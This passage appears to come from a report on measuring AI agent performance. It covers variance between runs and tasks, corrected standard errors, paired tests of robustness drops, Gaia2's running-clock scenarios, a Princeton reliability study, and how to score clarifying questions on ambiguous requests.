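*SWE-agent* (2024) reports an older experiment with a similar split. A GPT-4 agent attempted the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Lite six times. Its average score was 17.9 percent and its pass@2 was 23.9 percent. These figures imply that differences between tasks account for about 60 percent of the variance. The six scores were all between 17.3 and 18.7 percent, although the agent solved 32.7 percent of the tasks at least once. All six runs used the same tasks, so the spread of their scores contains none of the variance between tasks, and an error estimate of half a point based on that spread would be too small.

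Even when the tasks are fixed, scores can differ between runs by more than the improvements that researchers report. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model always choose its most likely next token. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

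Some of the variance within tasks comes from the grader. In *ShellBench*, a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. Koc and colleagues had 40 unchanged submissions graded repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail. Repeats average out such inconsistency but not a consistent bias. In a sample of 278 verdicts on single criteria, the grader passed 16 percent of the criteria that human annotators failed and failed 8 percent of those they passed. The choice of criteria affects the score even more. Removing the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information raises Astra's score from 62.5 to 74.7 percent, a larger change than the sampling error of a 100-task test.

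### Counting repeats as new tasks

A tester who runs 160 tasks three times has 480 results, but putting n = 480 into the formula for the standard error treats them all as independent. The errors published in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) mostly fit this calculation. On 160 phone-assistant scenarios that test whether a model can carry out long sequences of actions, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 69.2 ± 2.1 percent over three runs. For 480 independent results, the standard error is √(0.692 × 0.308/480), which is 2.1 points. The errors for most other models also fit 480 results. Grok-4's error is wider and fits 160 results, as if each scenario had been run only once. The errors for Qwen3-235B Thinking also fit 160 results on the benchmark's other sets of scenarios, but not on this one.

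The published error of 2.1 points is too small for predicting results on new scenarios of the same kind and too large for describing only these 160. If 63 percent of the variance lies between tasks here too, the error is 3.2 points for new scenarios and 1.3 points for these 160, where the variance between tasks can be ignored. The 63 percent is an assumption here, because the benchmark is different and the model is from 2025.

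Correcting the standard errors can change a conclusion. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking scored 62.1 percent on the same set, 7.1 points below GPT-5. If the runs were independent, that gap would be 2.3 times its standard error, above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, but with the corrected errors it is only about 1.5 times. Comparing the models scenario by scenario might still establish GPT-5's lead, but that requires the individual results.

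The share of variance that lies between tasks equals the correlation ρ between two runs of the same task. K runs of one task reduce the error as much as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) runs on different tasks. At ρ = 0.63, three runs of one task are equivalent to running 1.3 different tasks once each, and ten runs are equivalent to 1.5.

Allowing for easy and hard tasks does not remove all of this correlation. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, first predicted each agent's chance of success on each task from the agent's general ability and the task's difficulty. Repeated runs varied more than these predictions allowed, a pattern called overdispersion. Adding a parameter that let the chances scatter around the predictions markedly improved the fit on both competition mathematics and Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but the model without this parameter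 substantially underestimated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can find known security flaws in software, also found repeated attempts to be more correlated than a simple model allows. An agent may be weak on a particular task in a way that its general ability doesn't predict, and five failures on that task then provide little more information than one.

The same error can arise when a language model grades one answer several times. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a statistical model that treated repeated judgments as independent gave intervals about one-twelfth as wide as those from a model that allowed for correlation, on one of two test sets. The first model's intervals for the rate at which graders accept wrong answers did not contain the value computed from human labels in any of the 42 settings.

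### Tasks from the same source

Different instances can also resemble each other too closely to count as independent. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template, and tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on them. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when each set had one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it had ten problems from each of ten templates. The usual 95 percent confidence interval was equally wide in both cases, but it contained the target score in 99 percent of draws with 100 templates and only 51 percent with ten.

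The correction has the same form as the one for repeats. With m problems per template and a correlation ρ between problems from the same template, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74. With ten problems per template, the factor is 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. This predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times as large as with 100 templates, but Qiu measured one 3.5 times as large. The difference arose because the 100-template draws used up much of a limited pool of templates, which made their scores unusually stable. Once Qiu accounted for the size of the pool, the prediction was almost exact.

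In some benchmarks, it matters much less whether tasks share a source. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and for a typical system, a task's project explained only about 3 percent of the variance in results. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks drawn at random. A tester has to estimate the correlation between results on tasks from the same project, and can do so from earlier systems' results. Using ten randomly chosen earlier submissions, Qiu could predict the effect of using two or more projects to within 3 percent for a typical new submission.

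A test with a single source, such as a robustness test with one task family, cannot show how much its result would vary between sources. Qiu tried the standard remedy of resampling whole projects, but when the sample had only one project, the resulting intervals never contained the target score.

### Testing for a drop

Most robustness tests measure a change in score, and using the same tasks in both conditions makes that measurement more precise. Suppose a team attempts each of 100 tasks once at baseline and once under a perturbation. It solves 55 in both conditions, 15 only at baseline and 5 only under the perturbation, and fails 25 in both. Its score falls from 70 to 60 percent.

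Each lost task counts as 1, each gained task as −1 and every other task as 0. The mean of these values is the drop, 0.10. Their variance is the share of changed tasks minus the square of the drop, 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The standard error of the drop is √(0.19/100), or 4.4 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 points. With a different set of 100 tasks in each condition, the standard error would be 6.7 points and the interval would include zero. An exact test supports the paired result. If losses and gains were equally likely, the 20 changed tasks would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 5 in 4.1 percent of tests.

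The 15 lost tasks alone would be poor evidence of harm. Two runs of the same task under identical conditions give different results with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which averages to twice the within part across tasks. With Astra's value of 0.088, two baseline runs on 100 tasks would disagree on about 18 tasks, roughly nine in each direction. The evidence for a drop is the excess of losses over gains. Running the baseline twice shows how many results change without any perturbation, so a tester doesn't attribute every lost task to the perturbation.

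Pairing also makes repeats more valuable. The difficulty of a task affects both conditions and mostly cancels. What remains is the variation in the perturbation's effect from task to task, plus the luck of the runs in both conditions:

error² = (variance of the effect between tasks + 2 × within/K)/n

If the team in the example has the same within-task variance as Astra in both conditions, random variation between runs accounts for 0.175 of the 0.19 variance. Five runs per task in each condition would then reduce the standard error from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and five times as many tasks would reduce it to 1.9. New tasks were far better than repeats for estimating a score, but the two are nearly equal here for estimating a drop, and repeats save the work of writing new tasks. Repeats become less useful than new tasks if the perturbation ruins some tasks and leaves others untouched, because the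 effect then varies strongly between tasks.

### Telling two drops apart

To claim that one system is more robust than another, a tester has to show that their drops differ. The difference between two drops contains the noise of both. If each has a variance of 0.19 per task and they are independent, the difference has a variance of 0.38. The number of tasks needed also depends on power, which is the probability that the test detects a difference that really exists. For 80 percent power and the usual 5 percent threshold:

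n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance/difference²

Detecting a 10-point drop in one system's score takes about 150 tasks. Detecting a 10-point difference between two systems' drops takes about 300, and a 5-point difference takes about 1,200. With 100 tasks, the chance of detecting a 10-point difference is only 37 percent. Even if a 100-task test clearly separates a system's baseline score from its perturbed score, it is therefore usually too small to rank two systems by robustness.

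Testing one perturbation on 300 tasks takes 1,200 runs, because each task must be run under two conditions for each of two systems. At Astra's average cost per attempt, those runs would cost about $1,300 for single agents. Running each task five times per system in each condition would reduce the number of tasks needed to about 80 under the assumptions above, but raise the total to 1,600 runs. Fewer tasks are needed if both systems tend to have larger drops on the same tasks, which a pilot test can check.

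Koc and colleagues treated the task as the unit in a paired comparison of two models. Gemini 4 Carbon broke a safety criterion in 20.6 percent of its runs and Astra in 9.4 percent. They resampled the tasks for both models together and got a 95 percent interval of 6.4 to 16.1 points for the 11.1-point gap. The interval was almost ten points wide, despite 4,500 runs per model, because there were only 100 tasks.

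### Choosing a score for robustness

Noise doesn't affect all the robustness scores in use the same way. The table shows what to expect from a system that the perturbation doesn't affect. This system has Astra's success rate and variances, and attempts the same 100 tasks once in every condition, or three times for pass^3.

| Score | True value | Expected result | Cause of the discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
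| Difference from baseline | 0 | 0, with a standard error of 4.2 points | |
| Ratio to baseline, uncapped | 1 | About 1, with a standard error of 0.07 | |
| Ratio to baseline, capped at 1 | 1 | 0.97 | The cap removes only upward errors |
| Score in the worst of ten conditions | 62.5% | About 58% | The tester selects the unluckiest condition |
| pass^3 under perturbation | 48.8% | 48.8% | |

The capped ratio penalises this system for noise. In about half of all tests, the perturbed score happens to be higher than the baseline, and the cap lowers the ratio to 1. In most of the others the ratio is below 1, so the average is also below 1. With 20 tasks instead of 100, the expected value falls to about 0.94, and the same system looks less robust only because the test was smaller. A system with more consistent runs receives a smaller penalty even if the perturbation affects neither system. Averaging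 capped ratios over many conditions does not help, because each has the same bias. A tester can avoid most of this bias by averaging the scores before dividing, leaving the ratio uncapped and reporting an interval.

The difference is the easiest score to test because the paired standard error applies directly. But it treats a fall from 90 to 80 percent the same as a fall from 20 to 10 percent, even though the second system has lost half of its successes. The uncapped ratio shows that loss but becomes unstable when the baseline is low. Publishing the paired results for every task lets readers compute either score.

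The worst condition matters to anyone who expects an adversary or cannot predict where the system will be used. But the lowest of ten noisy scores is usually too low, and this bias grows with the number of conditions. Repeating the worst-scoring condition and reporting the new runs separately corrects for this. If the low score was due to bad luck, most of the drop should disappear in the new runs.

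pass^k suits uses in which a system has to succeed every time. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that average accuracy measures capability and does not establish reliability, and they recommend reporting how often all of k attempts succeed. The score reacts strongly to small losses of consistency. If a perturbation lowers the chance of success on a task from 90 to 80 percent, pass^5 falls from 59 to 33 percent. It also requires an unbiased calculation. If a system solves a task in c of N runs, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the N runs. For four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 4/10, whereas cubing the observed 80 percent gives 51 percent.

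A low pass^k under perturbation can reflect an inconsistent baseline. Astra fails at least one of three attempts in about half of all cases without perturbation, so a robustness test has to report pass^k with and without perturbation. Pass^k and the single-attempt pass rate can also rank systems differently. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 63.0 percent of single attempts in the Claude Code scaffold and 61.0 percent in a simpler scaffold called Pi, but its pass^3 was lower in Claude Code, at 44.7 percent against 48.3 percent. Both gaps are small for a 100-task test.

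None of these team scores can be calculated from the members' scores alone. If each attempt had an independent 62.5 percent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 94.7 percent of the time, but Astra reached only 75.1 percent because its failures were concentrated on the same tasks. Three copies of Astra working separately would face the same limit, even with a perfect judge choosing among their answers. Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying component reliabilities as if failures were independent. A tester therefore has to run the whole team in every condition and count each task the team attempts as one result, however many agents took part.

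## Tests in environments that change

Samvelyan and colleagues released the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) in 2019, and it became a standard test for teams of agents that learn by trial and error. The agents were small neural networks, not language models. In SMAC, each agent controls one unit in a battle from the video game StarCraft II and sees only what is near that unit. The team must defeat an army controlled by the game's own software. Every battle on a given map starts with the same units in the same places.

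In *SMACv2* (2022), Ellis and colleagues trained policies that received little more than the number of the current time step. These policies could win on many of the maps without seeing the enemy. In an environment without chance, the start never varies and an action always has the same effect, so a fixed list of actions leads through the same states every time. The best list then scores as well as the best policy that observes the battlefield. Observing only helps if the team can be in different situations at the same time step. Ellis and colleagues therefore drew new start positions and unit types at random for each battle.

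Language-model agents rarely attempt one benchmark millions of times, but a fixed environment can still inflate their scores. The tasks and solutions may appear in a model's training data, or a company may train its model in the benchmark's own environment. Developers who rewrite their prompts after every failed run also gradually fit the team to those particular instances. If the five calendars in the meeting example always had Tuesday at 10:00 free, the assistants could announce that slot without opening a calendar. Testers can adapt the blind policies in *SMACv2* into a simple check by giving the team observations from a different instance and counting how many tasks it still solves.

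### Variation between runs and change during a run

Random start positions vary the environment between runs. In the meeting example, the tester would fill the calendars differently each time or have the calendar tool write dates in another format. This tests whether the assistants read the calendars they are given. The calendars don't change during a run, so once the assistants have read them correctly, they can rely on that information until the run ends.

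Changing the environment during a run tests whether agents notice that something they knew is no longer true and revise their plan in time. For example, a tool may fail, a new appointment may appear, or a deadline may pass while the agents are still writing to each other.

A team can pass a test that varies the environment between runs and fail one that changes it during a run, or the reverse. Assistants that read all five calendars carefully, but only once, can cope with any set of calendars but will miss a dentist appointment that appears later. If the appointment appears at the same moment in every run, the environment changes during the run but never between runs, so a memorised answer still works.

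The live web also changes between runs in ways the tester cannot control, as it did in BrowseComp. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same web-research tasks on the live web and on stored copies of the reference pages. On the research tasks of MultiAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, scored 30.6 percent on the live web and 68.3 percent on the stored pages. Llama 3.1 70B scored 26.3 and 33.3 percent. In the live runs, some pages had vanished, some sites blocked automated visitors, and some pages contained so much advertising that they used up the agent's token budget. The researchers warn that the gap cannot be attributed to the changing web alone, because the stored collection also differed in content and form.

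### A simulated phone with a running clock

In most agent benchmarks, including τ-bench and SWE-bench, the environment is paused while the agent works. Meta's *ARE* (2025) argues that this pause removes much of what makes real work difficult, such as news that arrives while an agent is busy. Froger and colleagues built Gaia2, the benchmark of phone-assistant tasks, on the ARE simulation platform.

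Gaia2 simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar and a taxi service, which together offer 101 tools. The phone has ten versions, each belonging to a different invented person and holding 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of messages, contacts and appointments. A language model wrote this content from short descriptions of the owners.

The simulated phone's clock keeps running while the agent chooses its next action. If the model takes 40 seconds, 40 seconds pass on the phone, and an email may arrive in that time. When the agent has nothing to do, it can call a waiting tool that moves the simulation to the next event, so a scenario that covers several hours can finish in minutes. The clock stops after the agent reports to the user and starts again with the user's next message.

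An event graph determines what happens in each scenario. Every event is a node, and an arrow from one event to another means that the second can happen only after the first. Scenario writers can schedule an event for a fixed time, for some time after another event, or for when a condition becomes true. In one example, the user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from their mother and forward it to their father. The agent asks the mother in the chat app, but her answer arrives by email, so an agent that watches only the chat will miss it.

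The tester also decides which events the agent is notified about. At the lowest setting, the agent receives a notification only when the user writes. At the medium setting, which Froger and colleagues used for their main results, it is also notified of new emails, messages and calendar events. The published scores therefore show mainly how well agents react to a change after an alert. The test would be harder if the agent had to find the mother's email by checking the inbox.

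To score a run, a program compares the agent's write actions, which change the state of the phone, with a list that human annotators prepared. The agent may read and search freely. The program checks that the expected write actions occurred with the right content, in an order that respects their dependencies and, where timing matters, on time. It compares fixed values such as identification numbers exactly and uses a language model to check free text. The program agreed with human judgments on 98 percent of 450 runs, compared with 72 percent for a language model that judged whole runs by itself.

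People wrote 800 scenarios, 160 in each of five categories: Execution, Search, Ambiguity, Adaptability and Time. Froger and colleagues then made two altered versions of a subset of 160 scenarios, one with added noise and one with agents in place of apps, which added 320 more. The altered scenarios needed no new answer keys because the program checks changes to the phone, not the steps that led to them.

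Gaia2's environment changes a great deal during a run, but with the same starting state and random seed, it behaves identically every time. This makes results repeatable, but a model trained on these scenarios could learn when a particular email arrives. To rule this out, a tester would have to vary the times, senders and apps, as Ellis and colleagues varied the StarCraft units.

### What happened when the phone changed

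The table shows the percentage of successful runs for some of the models that Froger and colleagues tested. Each model worked as a single agent in the same simple scaffold and attempted every scenario three times. The overall score is the average across all seven sets of scenarios. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the strongest current systems.

| Model | Overall | Execution | Adaptability | Time | Noise |
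|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 42.1 | 69.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 34.6 | 52.7 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 18.2 | 31.9 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, extended thinking | 37.8 | 62.1 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.8 | 57.9 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8 | 39.2 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 20.1 | 34.2 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 |

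In an Adaptability scenario, an unexpected event requires the agent to change its plan. For example, the user arranges to view a property with a friend and asks the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. Every model in the table did worse on these scenarios than on Execution, which requires long sequences of actions on a phone where nothing unexpected happens. The two categories contain different tasks, so this comparison does not show how much the change itself lowered the scores. A tester could find out by running each Adaptability scenario again without the unexpected event and with the answer key adjusted. Kimi-K2 did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Execution but better on Adaptability, which suggests that adapting is partly a separate skill.

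The Time scenarios have deadlines. In one, the agent asks colleagues who will order a taxi and must order it itself if nobody answers within three minutes. GPT-5 did worse on the Time scenarios the longer it reasoned. Its score fell from 5.2 percent with minimal reasoning to 0.0 percent with high reasoning, while its Execution score more than doubled.

Froger and colleagues then repeated the Time scenarios with a clock that ignored the model's thinking time. GPT-5 (high) rose from 0.0 to 34.4 percent and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1 to 26.7 percent. This comparison isolates the effect of delay because the models and scenarios stay the same. GPT-5 could work out what to do in about a third of the scenarios but had always acted too late in the original test. A faster server might raise its score without any change to the model. The remaining failures have other causes. For instance, some scenarios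 require several actions almost at once, but the scaffold allows only one tool call per step.

In the Noise scenarios, tools sometimes fail or change their parameters, and irrelevant events such as spam emails interrupt the agent. The published results do not include scores for the same 160 scenarios without noise. If these scenarios have the same mix of categories as the full benchmark, the average over the five original categories can serve as a rough baseline. That average is 48.2 percent for GPT-5 (high), 37.6 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 28.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By this estimate, all three models kept about 73 percent of their baseline score under noise. The effect of failing tools cannot be separated from that of spam in this estimate.

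### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from March 2024 to May 2026, each as a single agent, on two benchmarks. One was the cleaned set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The other was GAIA, the predecessor of Gaia2, with 165 questions that each have one brief correct answer and require web searches, work with files or short programs.

They defined twelve measures in four groups.

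| Group | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| | Kinds of action, order of actions | Two measures of how similar the runs of one task are |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults, environment, prompts | Three ratios of perturbed to baseline accuracy, each capped at 1 |
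| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Three comparisons of the agent's stated confidence with its actual success |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, in tasks that had one |

The outcome measure drops steeply when runs of the same task have different results. A task that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. A task that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide rare but disastrous actions.

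Each robustness measure has its own perturbation. For prompts, GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences. For the environment, a program changed the format of the tools. In the airline tasks, "flight_number" became "flightNumber", 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and the results were wrapped in an extra layer of data. These two perturbations vary between runs but stay fixed within each run, whereas the fault test changes conditions during a run. For each tool call, a program injected a fault, such as a timeout, a server error or a refused connection, with probability 0.2.

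Most models scored close to the maximum on faults and formats, but several lost a considerable share of their accuracy on paraphrased GAIA questions. Most of the leading models handled paraphrased airline tasks well. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tools leave few ways to act on a request, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may start an entirely different search. Agents were not systematically less robust on harder GAIA questions.

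Overall reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over the 24 months, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. The newest models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, where wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

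The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, and a language model judged the safety of each run. The GAIA agents also searched the live web, so pages could change between the baseline and perturbed runs.

### Robust agents or mild perturbations?

A score near the maximum can mean that the agents are robust or that the perturbation hardly affected them. The published pseudocode for the fault test suggests that the second explanation accounts for part of the result. After injecting a fault, the program that wraps the tool retries the call up to three times before the agent sees anything. These retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The share of calls that reach the agent as a fault is therefore

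0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2 percent. If the program that Rabanser and colleagues ran follows the pseudocode, an agent that makes ten calls has only a 19 percent chance of seeing any fault at all. An agent that gave up at the first fault would still keep about 81 percent of its baseline accuracy. Without the hidden retries, 89 percent of ten-call runs would contain a fault, and the same agent would keep only 11 percent.

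Most of the faults were also easy to recognise, because 90 percent were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or connection failures, which all produce error messages. The other 10 percent were truncated, malformed or empty data. These can be more dangerous because an agent may mistake an empty list of appointments for a free day. At the rates in the pseudocode, about one call in 480 would return such data.

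The format changes were also moderate. Rabanser and colleagues defined a severe level, which shortens "flight_number" to "flt_no" and replaces the name of a cabin class with a single letter, but tested at the medium level. They acknowledge that their perturbations cover only a small part of the changes agents encounter in use and omit, for example, reorganised databases and new tool versions.

Mild perturbations can still be realistic. Commercial software often retries failed calls automatically, so a company whose tools fail only occasionally can take some reassurance from the results. The study does not establish how the same agents would cope with a long outage or with wrong data that looks correct. The Noise results from Gaia2 are a reason for caution. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were in both studies, and on the rough estimate above, each lost about a quarter of its successes there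 when tools failed and spam arrived. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this loss to stronger faults alone.

In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the Princeton team calls it counterintuitive that models tolerate technical faults but do worse when instructions are reworded. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because every run in the paraphrase test had a reworded instruction, while most runs in the fault test may have contained no visible fault. Some paraphrases may also have lost a detail of the task, since the program that filtered them removed formatting errors and very short texts but did not compare their meaning with the original.

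A tester can check whether high scores reflect robust agents or mild perturbations by recording how many faults each agent encountered and raising the fault rate until scores fall. The tester can also include a deliberately fragile agent, such as one that stops at the first error. If it scores as well as the others, the test is too easy to show whether they are robust. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks with adjustable settings that let testers rename fields, reorder responses and set the fault rate. They also advise repeating tests over time, since an agent that passed once may fail after its tools change.

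### Raising the pressure step by step

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* describes a test designed to vary the strength of each disturbance. A single agent moves through a square grid, collects three keys and leaves through a door. It sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it, some of which may be shown incorrectly, and it can use energy to look further or to reveal hidden cells. Dangerous cells spread during the game. Every 25 steps the "weather" may change how reliably actions work, and every 50 steps the agent jumps to another place. After 100 steps, its moves fail more often or its sensing uses more energy.

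The researchers ran five models on 50 random games for each of three grid sizes, with all disturbances active. Each score is the percentage of games won.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The random maps prevent an agent from winning with a memorised route, and the disturbances force it to revise its plan. But the results include no baseline without disturbances, so they do not show how much the disturbances lower scores. With 50 games, a score near 40 percent has a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points, so the ranking of the four best models may be partly due to chance.

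The late change in the agent's abilities probably had little influence on the games that agents won. It came only after step 100, and winning games lasted 23 to 85 steps on average, depending on the model and the grid. The exception was Qwen3's single win, which took 110 steps. GPT-5 mini's wins on the smallest grid averaged 23 steps, so many ended before the first change of weather. A test can only measure how agents respond to a change if the change comes before they finish the task.

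The researchers also tested disturbances one at a time, at increasing levels. Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 won more often with a moderate amount of false information than with less, and it won almost every game when it jumped to another place every ten steps. The paper offers possible reasons, for example that a jump lets the agent explore a new area without having to travel there. However, each level was tested in only five games. An agent with an even chance of winning would win at least four of five games 19 percent of the time, so a curve with several points will often have a peak by chance.

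A statistical model that predicted wins and losses from nine properties of each game was right about 60 percent of the time. This is weak evidence about the causes of failure, because always predicting a loss would have been right 59 to 71 percent of the time for the four better AI models in the main games. Raising one disturbance at a time is a sound method, but it needs far more games at each level.

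### What these tests leave open for teams

Most of this evidence comes from agents that work alone. The Princeton study and the grid game used single agents, as did Gaia2 except in the scenarios that replace apps with agents. The StarCraft tests used teams, but the agents in them were trained policies that did not negotiate in language.

REALM-Bench (Geng and Chang, 2025) comes closer to testing how systems handle change. It contains planning and scheduling problems for multi-agent systems, and testers can adjust how many plans run in parallel, how much they depend on each other and how often something unexpected happens. In one problem, relatives have to coordinate airport pick-ups and cooking for a Thanksgiving dinner when a flight is delayed. The delay affects more than the traveller, because the driver may also have to watch the oven. Such a disruption tests whether a team can find everything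 that depends on the changed fact. But the quality of the final plan alone does not show how information about the change spread through the team, which depends on who received it first.

None of these studies compares a fault that affects one member with the same fault affecting everyone. In the meeting example, if the fourth assistant's calendar tool stops working, only that assistant sees the error message, and the other four know about the problem only if it tells them. If the tool instead returns an empty calendar, the fourth assistant may report that every hour is free. Yu and colleagues did compare local errors with shared ones, but those errors were in the input from the start, whereas a tool can fail after the team has agreed on a slot.

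A test of this question would need at least three conditions: no fault, a fault in one assistant's tool and the same fault in all five tools. It should also vary which assistant the fault affects, since a fault in the coordinator's tools may do more damage than one in an ordinary member's. The tester could record the final slot, whether the affected assistant reported the fault and how many messages the team needed to recover.

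When a team of agents is compared with a single agent, the team may lose more successes simply because it makes more tool calls and so meets more faults. If 2.1 percent of calls have visible faults, a single agent that makes ten calls has a 19 percent chance of meeting at least one, while a team of five agents that make ten calls each has a 65 percent chance. A tester can hold the fault rate per call constant to see how the systems would perform in use, or hold the number of faults per run constant to see how well each system handles a fault. The two comparisons can favour different systems.

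A change that only one member learns about raises a similar problem. If the dentist appointment appears in the fourth calendar after everyone has accepted Tuesday at 09:00, the fourth assistant has to reopen the decision, and the others have to give up a plan that still looks fine to them. A tester could add the appointment before the first proposal, during the negotiation or after the agreement, in separate runs. Comparing the runs would show whether teams become less willing to revise a plan after agreeing on it.

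A running clock may also affect teams more than single agents, since the centralised teams in Kim and colleagues' study took almost four times as many turns per task. Sub-agents working in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, but when assistants negotiate and each waits for the previous message, the delays add up. GPT-5 (high) missed all its deadlines in Gaia2 even when working alone. Repeating the Time scenarios with teams, with and without counting the time spent on thinking and messages, would show how much of any loss comes from slow coordination.

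## Tests with ambiguous instructions

Most perturbations don't change the correct outcome. For example, if a calendar tool fails, the assistants should still book the same meeting. But changing the instruction can change what the system should do, so the tester has to decide the correct response before the test begins. The table shows four kinds of change to one request.

| Change | What the assistants receive | Right response |
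|---|---|---|
| None | "Find 20 minutes on Thursday, before the 10:00 client call" | Book a slot that suits all five people |
| Paraphrase | "need everyone for 20 min thurs, before the 10am client call" | Book as before |
| Missing detail | "Find 20 minutes on Thursday, before the client call", with calls at 10:00 and 15:00 | Look up which call is meant, or ask |
| Contradiction | "Find 20 minutes on Thursday afternoon, before the 10:00 client call" | Report the conflict |
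| Impossible request | The original request, with no common free slot before 10:00 | Decline, or propose another time |

Some paraphrases in the Princeton study may have left out a necessary detail, as a paraphrase that drops "10:00" would. The assistants should look for the missing detail before asking the user, since an earlier message may specify which call the user means. They can spot a contradiction by reading the request, but they have to check the calendars to find out that a request is impossible. Users also make confident mistakes, such as mentioning an 11:00 call that the calendar lists at 10:00. *When and What to Ask* (2026) tests wrong claims separately from missing details, because a model can be good at noticing missing details and still accept whatever the user says.

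### Matched clear and ambiguous versions

To test whether a system recognises a missing detail, a tester can take a clear request, remove the detail, and run both versions on the same calendars. A system that asks a question before every booking would score perfectly on the ambiguous versions, so the tester also needs the clear ones, where those questions are unnecessary. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information.

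Pairs of clear and ambiguous instructions can be easy to build. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) deletes words such as "black" and "leather" from shopping requests and removes either the object or its destination from household tasks, leaving instructions like "put a mug somewhere". A label records which version of the task the agent received.

Deleting a word from a request doesn't always make it ambiguous. Someone who asks for a mug to go "somewhere" may be happy with any shelf. The tester has to confirm that the shortened request allows at least two outcomes, that one of them is wrong, and that the missing detail isn't available elsewhere. For this reason, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its versions across requests, tool names, tool descriptions and error messages.

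The test also needs someone to answer the model's questions. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) gives models a programming task in four forms: complete, ambiguous, ambiguous with a chance to ask, and ambiguous with the right questions and answers already supplied. If a model fails even with the answers supplied, asking better questions would not have helped. If the model has no way to resolve the ambiguity, a test may measure only luck. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of a task that omits a file path the grader later assumes, so the score reflects guesswork.

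### Scoring questions and guesses

Suppose a tester has 100 clear requests and an ambiguous version of each, with two equally likely readings. The systems always get correct answers to the questions they ask, and their only mistakes come from choosing the wrong reading. Each correctly scheduled meeting earns 1 point. Each question takes some of the requester's time, for which the tester deducts either 0.1 or 0.3 points.

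| | Never asks | Always asks | Asks selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on ambiguous requests | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Questions on clear requests | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Right guesses | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong guesses | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Correct meetings, ambiguous only | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Correct meetings, all 200 | 150 | 200 | 190 |
| Score at 0.1 per question | 150 | 180 | 181 |
| Score at 0.3 per question | 150 | 140 | 163 |

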